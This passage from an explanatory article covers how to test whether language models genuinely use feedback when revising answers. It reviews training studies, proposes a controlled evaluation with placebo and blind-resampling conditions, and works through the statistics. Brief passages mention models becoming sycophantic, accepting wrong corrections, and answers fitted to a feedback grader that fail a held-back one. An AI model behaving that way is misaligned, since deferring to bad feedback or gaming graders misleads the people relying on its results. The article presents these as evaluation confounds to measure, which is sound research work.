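Averaged over the eight rows, training added 4.7 points to the first attempt and only 1.1 to the gain from feedback. The paper treats the first attempt mainly as a check that training did no harm, and emphasises the later turns, where its method beats other multi-turn training methods. Compared with the untrained model, though, most of the improvement came on the first attempt, before any feedback. The gain rose substantially only for Qwen3 1.7B on MBPP. This comparison is slightly unfair to the trained models because they had fewer problems left to solve. On medium LiveCodeBench problems, for example, the normalised gain rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

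Cook and colleagues have cleaner evidence. They trained Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 olympiad problems in conversations of up to four turns with a teacher that had the correct answer. Gemma earned a reward if it solved the problem before the conversation ended. They trained a second copy on single attempts, with four times as many samples per problem to keep the amount of computation comparable. On new problems, the two copies did about equally well on the first attempt. With feedback, the copy trained on conversations pulled further ahead over ten turns, even though its training conversations had lasted at most four.

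Klissarov and colleagues found the same pattern using the same model and problems from the same source. The two papers share most of their authors, so this is hardly an independent replication.

### Transfer to a fresh task

When Cook and colleagues tested the mathematics-trained model on LiveCodeBench, its first attempts were no better than the untrained model's, but it improved more with feedback from a teacher with access to test results. Training on code also helped a model use feedback on mathematics problems.

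Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics and tested it with a teacher on three other kinds of problem. Its score rose from 42% to 56% on language puzzles, from 33.3% to 37.0% on competitive programming and from 20.5% to 23.6% on ARC-AGI. Ordinary training on single attempts changed none of these scores by more than 0.6 points. The scores combine the first attempt with later ones, so they don't show how much of the rise came from feedback. The language puzzles account for two-thirds of the average improvement.

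Alternatively, the models may have learned only to stop repeating themselves. In one published example, the original Gemini gave the same wrong answer to an equation three times, despite two detailed comments, and had stopped reasoning by the last turn. The trained version gave three different answers, the last one correct. A habit of trying something different after every failure would raise scores on almost any task, even if the model ignored what the comments said. One could test this by giving both versions placebo feedback with no useful content and checking whether the trained one still improves more.

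In another test, Cook and colleagues used mathematics problems whose statements arrive one piece at a time. A new guess is little use until the missing facts have appeared, so simply retrying is a poor explanation for at least part of the improvement.

| Training | Whole problem at once | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 62.7% |
| Single attempts | 94.4% | 63.7% |
| Conversations | 94.1% | 69.9% |

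Both kinds of training helped by about two points when the model got the whole problem at once, but only training on conversations helped much when the problem came in pieces. The model had never trained on incomplete problems, so it seems to have learned something about using information given later in a conversation. Training on conversations alone also led the model to ask more questions. Training it first on examples of useful questions and then on conversations made it over five times as likely as the original model to ask for clarification, and it guessed too early much less often.

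### Transfer to another feedback source

Skill at using feedback also doesn't seem tied to the habits of one particular teacher. Cook and colleagues trained students with teachers of different strengths, then tested them all with Gemma 3 12B as the teacher. The choice of training teacher made little difference. Using a stronger teacher during the test did help, as one would expect if its comments are better.

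The move from mathematics to code also changed the information the teacher had, from the correct answer to test results. But in both cases a cooperative model turned that information into advice. Feedback from a vague customer or a mistaken colleague would be a harder test of whether the skill carries over.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. In the training described here, accepting a correction is nearly always the right move, because the teacher has privileged information. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their method could encourage sycophancy, but leave the question to later research. On a benchmark with broken tasks, a model that had become too trusting would be credited with more false corrections and appear to have improved.

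### Transfer to working without feedback

Li and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from feedback and then solve problems without it. During training, the model made eight attempts at each mathematics problem. If all eight failed, GPT-4o commented on them and the model tried again, for up to two more rounds. In the main tests, the model had one attempt and no comments.

Training with comments raised Qwen3-4B's average over eight benchmarks from 50.3% to 68.4%, compared with 61.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning on correct and incorrect answers. It beat ordinary training by about six points on each of the three benchmarks outside pure mathematics. It also gave the model more attempts at the hardest problems, which may explain part of the gain. But when a much weaker model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote the comments, the average was 61.3%, practically the same as with ordinary training. When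 a frozen copy of the original Qwen3-4B wrote them, it was 65.6%. The extra attempts were available in every case, so the quality of the comments seems to have mattered.

These gains, though, are in solving problems, not in revising answers. The researchers let GPT-4o comment during a test on TheoremQA, whose questions require theorems. Their model led at every turn, but it also started ahead, so the lead alone doesn't show that it learned more from the comments.

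Skill at using feedback carried over unevenly when Klissarov and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained Gemini on ten interactive tasks without a teacher, such as finding a way through a maze. It improved by 4.8 points on average, but three tasks account for 40 of the 48 points in total. On one of those three, decoding circuits, ordinary single-attempt training did better. On a code-editing benchmark, the score fell from 21.3% to 18.7%.

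They also trained a model to predict the teacher's comments, then had it criticise its own work without seeing the answers. It did better this way than with a teacher who had them. This is the most encouraging result for real self-correction, especially since the models in RefineBench hardly improved on their own. However, the paper's usual measure counts a problem as solved once any attempt is right. If that applies here, some of the improvement could come from extra attempts.

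## How can one test tell these explanations apart?

Most experiments described so far controlled for one or two explanations of a rising score. One test can control for all five, because the controls can all use the same tasks and first attempts.

### The procedure

1. State the claim before running anything. "Model X is good at using feedback" is too vague. "Within five attempts, model X solves more tasks with a diagnosis than with a placebo notice" specifies the help, the limit and the control. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network that includes the US, the UK, the EU and Japan, likewise tells evaluators to define what they are measuring in advance.

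2. Generate the tasks, check that they are valid, and set a random sample aside before measuring difficulty. The target panel filters only the rest. The sample later shows how much the model gains on tasks that nobody chose because models failed them. A few dozen other tasks should go to tuning the feedback prompts, since NAAIMES calls tuning on the final test data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". It suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning as a starting point. That seems far too many when only the wording of a few messages needs tuning, and the guide itself adds that the absolute number matters more.

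3. Measure first attempts afresh on every selected task, and keep the tasks that the model now solves. This takes regression to the mean out of the starting score.

4. Give every task to every feedback condition. Each failed first attempt branches into four separate conversations, one each for blind resampling, a placebo notice, diagnostic feedback and privileged feedback. The model carries nothing over from one branch to another, whereas a person who had already tried a problem couldn't forget it. All branches need the same amount of randomness. Verma found before the main experiment that a model with no randomness returned the same program on every retry, which would have made blind resampling worthless.

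5. Match the token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and reasoning tokens towards one limit, which seems right, because feedback makes prompts longer. The tokens that a model spends writing the feedback belong in the accounts too. Verma also caught a limit that restricted one condition and not another, so that the difference in scores partly measured which answers fitted.

6. Score everything twice. The feedback grader decides when a conversation stops. A held-back grader then marks the accepted answer, and it should mark the first attempts as well.

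7. Repeat the main comparison on new variants, made from seed tasks that played no part in the first round, without changing the prompts or the rules.

### An invented example

Suppose a tester runs this procedure on 400 selected tasks (all the numbers here are invented). The model gets up to five attempts in total at each task, and the conversation stops at the first accepted answer.

| Condition | Tasks solved | Score | Change from the row above |
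|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 160 | 40% | |
| Blind resampling | 232 | 58% | +18 |
| Placebo notice | 220 | 55% | −3 |
| Diagnostic feedback | 252 | 63% | +8 |
| Privileged feedback | 300 | 75% | +12 |
| Privileged feedback, held-back grader | 280 | 70% | −5 |

A paper that gave results only for the first attempt and the privileged condition would report a gain of 35 points. The table splits that gain into changes of +18, −3, +8 and +12 points.

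The 18 points come from giving the model four more tries. The −3 is the combined effect of showing the model its failed answer and telling it the answer was wrong. Separating these two effects would take another condition.

The 8-point difference comes from the diagnosis's information about the error and is the best evidence in the table that the model uses feedback. For deciding whether to pay for diagnoses, the more relevant figure is diagnostic feedback's advantage over blind resampling, which is only 5 points.

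The 12 points come from letting the writer of the feedback see the solution. The messages may have given away part of the answer, or the writer may have made fewer mistakes about what was wrong. Cupiał and colleagues tested the effect of showing the solution with four Gemma 4 models, each used both as the teacher, which writes the feedback, and as the student. On Linguini's language puzzles, showing the teacher the answer raised the average score after ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%. On ARC-AGI-1, the score rose only from 36.2% to 40.8%. On Codeforces, where the teacher already had test results, the reference solution made almost no difference. The gain evidently depends on how much the teacher could have worked out without the solution, so it is still necessary to check the messages for leaked answers.

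Finally, 20 of the 300 answers that passed the feedback grader fail the held-back one. These answers account for five points that are specific to the feedback grader, which leaves a gain of 30. The first attempts need rescoring too, because the held-back grader might be stricter. If it also lowered the first-attempt score from 40% to 38%, the gain on the held-back grader would be 32 points, and only three of the five points would have appeared during revision.

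*Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) does similar arithmetic for pipelines in which one model revises another's draft. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o-mini scored 33.3%. Gemini Flash scored 87.4% when it revised those answers, but it scored 89.9% without any draft and 90.4% with an empty placeholder instead of a draft. The gain over GPT-4o-mini's score is therefore not evidence that revision helped.

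In Ning and colleagues' programming tests on LiveCodeBench, a review prompt containing an empty program, which offers no advice, raised scores by 25.9 points for one pair of models and 42.9 for the other, compared with asking for a solution directly. They think this placebo helped the models produce a complete program that handled its input and output properly. If so, much of the rise is about format, and a tester should give the same output instructions in every condition.

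### Why the order matters

The steps in the table would add up to 35 in any order, but the size of each step could depend on the order. Ning and colleagues accept that the parts of such a split can interact.

In İşcan's 290 hard cases, the effect of adding failed test results depends heavily on whether the model already has the failed program. The model solves 26 cases with neither, 8 with only the program, 15 with only the tests, and 26 with both. Adding the tests therefore raises the number of solved cases by 18 if the model has the program and lowers it by 11 if it doesn't. This makes some sense, because a report of a failed test is hard to use without the program that failed.

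Averaging the two orders would give the tests +3.5 cases but hide the interaction. It is better to choose the order before seeing the results and publish the score of every condition, so that readers can subtract in any order. In the invented test, the 8 points therefore measure how much a diagnosis helps a model that can already see its failed answer, and a diagnosis on its own might help less.

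### Testing diagnosis against placebo

Diagnostic feedback solved 32 more tasks than the placebo notice. To tell whether that could be luck, one needs the results task by task:

| | Solved with diagnosis | Not solved with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with placebo | 196 | 24 |
| Not solved with placebo | 56 | 124 |

The 320 tasks with the same result in both conditions don't help to decide between them. If the diagnosis made no difference, the other 80 should split roughly 40 to 40. They split 56 to 24. McNemar's test, in the form that *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses for programs run under several prompts, turns this into

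χ² = (56 − 24)² / (56 + 24) = 12.8

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 12.8 or more about once in 3,000 tests. Ning and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version of the test, which would give 12.0 here.

When two methods' results differ on only a few tasks, an exact calculation is safer. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, in which a new method fixes eight and breaks one. The gain is 35 percentage points, but it rests on the nine tasks whose results changed, and the exact p-value is 0.039.

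The same counts also give a margin of error. With b tasks solved only with diagnosis, c solved only with placebo and N tasks in all, the standard error of the difference is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/N ) / N

The standard error is 2.2 points, so the 95% interval for the 8-point difference runs from about 3.7 to 12.3. If the tester had used different tasks for the two conditions, the standard error would have been 3.5 points, and reducing it to 2.2 would have required nearly 1,000 tasks per condition. This is the main statistical reason for giving every task to every condition.

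The −3 is much less certain. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/N). For a score of 55% on 400 tasks, that is about 2.5 points, so a drop of three could easily be noise. By the same formula, an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference requires about 300 tasks, and the same chance of detecting a 3-point difference requires about 2,200. A benchmark the size of LiveCodeBench-Plus, with 91 tasks, could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more.

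The invented test makes three comparisons between neighbouring feedback conditions, which increases the probability that at least one will appear significant by chance. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05. The diagnosis result passes easily. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies such corrections to every pair of models. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, concludes that rankings of several models need both pairing and a correction of this kind. The step from the first attempt to blind resampling needs no such test, since a score that counts any success can't fall with more attempts.

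### Turns, seeds and repeated runs

Five attempts at 400 tasks produce up to 2,000 graded answers per condition. These answers are not independent, because a hard task is hard on every turn, a model often repeats its mistakes, and a solved task stays solved. Treating each turn as a separate observation could shrink the calculated standard error from 2.2 points to about 1, even though there are still only 400 tasks.

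The remedy is to treat the whole conversation as one unit. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data at random, should draw tasks and keep all their turns and conditions together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with questions and their paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Several evolved tasks may descend from one seed. If the 400 tasks came from 150 seeds, the bootstrap should draw seeds rather than tasks.

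Running the whole test again is a different kind of repetition. It reduces the luck in the model's answers, but not the luck in which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. Wang separates the two. For R runs on N independent tasks,

standard error = √( (D + P/R) / N )

where D is how much the true difference between conditions varies from task to task, and P is how much it varies from run to run on the same task. Here D + P is 0.194. Wang found that P is usually the larger part, so suppose it makes up three-quarters.

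| Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points |
| 3 | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 1.4 points |
| Unlimited | 1.1 points |

With several runs, each task has a success rate in each condition instead of a single yes or no. Subtracting the placebo rate from the diagnosis rate gives one difference per task, and the standard error is calculated from how these 400 differences vary. Each run needs its own first attempts, because otherwise a lucky or unlucky set of first answers would affect every run in the same way.

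Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary from run to run. They ran three models in different set-ups on SWE-bench Verified, ten times each, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and turning the randomness setting to zero didn't remove the variation. They calculate that, at a typical level of noise, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

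Those numbers only cover run-to-run noise on the same 500 tasks. Whether that is enough depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 announcement, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, D drops out of the formula, and enough runs will make the error as small as one likes. A claim about using feedback in general concerns the wider population, and no number of runs on the same 400 tasks will get its standard error below 1.1 points.

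### Reading the results

| Explanation | Pattern that points to it |
|---|---|
| The model used the feedback | Diagnosis beats both placebo and blind resampling, on the held-back grader and on new variants |
| Extra attempts | Blind resampling rises about as much as diagnosis |
| The feedback gave the answer away | Privileged feedback is far ahead of diagnosis, and the same messages also help a model too weak for the tasks |
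| Selection of failed tasks | The fresh first-attempt score is well above the recorded one, or the gain mostly disappears on the set-aside tasks |
| Fitting to the grader | Scores rise on the feedback grader but much less on the held-back one, and the gap is wider than under blind resampling |

Real results will usually fit more than one row, as the invented ones do. About half of the 35 points come from extra attempts. Another 8 points, about a quarter, would be good evidence of using feedback if the diagnosis condition also holds up on the held-back grader, but the example doesn't include that score.

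The set-aside tasks are easier, so a smaller gain on them may only mean that fewer tasks were left to solve. It is therefore more useful to compare diagnosis with placebo on the tasks that the model failed at first. If the difference is large on the selected tasks and close to zero on the set-aside ones, the benefit may depend on the kind of task that the target panel fails. False corrections on broken tasks could also produce this pattern, so someone should read a sample of the conversations before deciding.

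### What to cut when money is short

One run of the invented test takes 400 first attempts, up to 3,840 retries and up to 1,920 written messages. NAAIMES says it is an open question which practices an evaluator with limited resources should put first, so the order below is a judgement.

If the test has to be shortened, attempts beyond the fifth can be cut first. In Cupiał and colleagues' experiment with thirteen students and thirteen teachers, the first five attempts produced 71% to 87% of the ten-attempt gain. Cutting much further is risky, because a low limit on attempts can bias the comparison towards feedback. On Terminal-Bench, McFadyen and colleagues found that models told whether they were right reached 90% of their eventual gain by the fifth submission, while models that weren't told needed up to 14.

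The next condition to drop is whichever kind of written feedback the claim doesn't mention. If the claim is about diagnoses from a model that hasn't seen the answer, the privileged condition is interesting but unnecessary, and cutting it saves a quarter of the retries and half of the messages. The choice between the other two controls also depends on the claim: blind resampling is needed to show that feedback beats starting again, and the placebo notice is needed to show that the content of the feedback matters. If only one can stay, blind resampling is usually the better choice, since starting again is the alternative that a user actually has.

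The repeat on new variants can be limited to that one comparison. Fresh first attempts should stay in any case, because the starting score can't be trusted without them. The held-back grader should also stay because, although someone has to write it, it only has to mark existing answers.

That leaves the choice between more tasks and more runs. If tasks are free, more tasks are always better. With the values above, 400 tasks run once give a standard error of 2.2 points, while 200 tasks run twice give 2.5. Work on search engines that *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) cites also found that covering more topics can improve comparisons for the same amount of judging. But evolved tasks can be expensive to make and check. If a new task costs t and one run of a task through all the conditions costs r, the most efficient number of runs is

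R = √( (P/D) × (t/r) )

If P is three times D, a task costs $20 and a run costs $5, this gives about 3.5, so three or four runs. The most expensive scientific questions cost $114 to generate, and at that price it would be about eight runs.

### A minimum report

Current guidance covers much of what a report on such a test needs. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 with a section on analysing and reporting results, and NAAIMES built on that draft in July. It recommends that evaluators keep full logs, the model version and all settings, and state how they combine several attempts into one score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, has a template for reporting the number of items, how the evaluators chose a subset, who wrote the answer key, and the uncertainty across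 full runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing paired differences with their standard errors when comparing models.

A feedback test needs a few more details. For the invented test, they would fit in a short table:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task selection rule | 900 valid tasks, 100 set aside at random; from the other 800, the 400 that the target panel failed most often |
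| Feedback text | Full prompts for all four conditions, with 50 sample messages |
| Who saw the answer | Nobody in the diagnostic condition; the feedback writer in the privileged one |
| Crediting rule | Any of five attempts counts; the conversation stops at the first accepted answer |
| Cost | Total tokens per condition, including the feedback writer's |
| First and last scores | 40% at first; 58%, 55%, 63% and 75% at the end; 70% for privileged feedback on the held-back grader |
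| Uncertainty | Diagnosis minus placebo: 8 points, standard error 2.2, one run (56 tasks against 24) |

Under this crediting rule, the final scores can't include correct answers that became wrong after revision. To count these, a tester also has to send a neutral revision request after some of the 160 correct first answers and check how many are still correct at the end.
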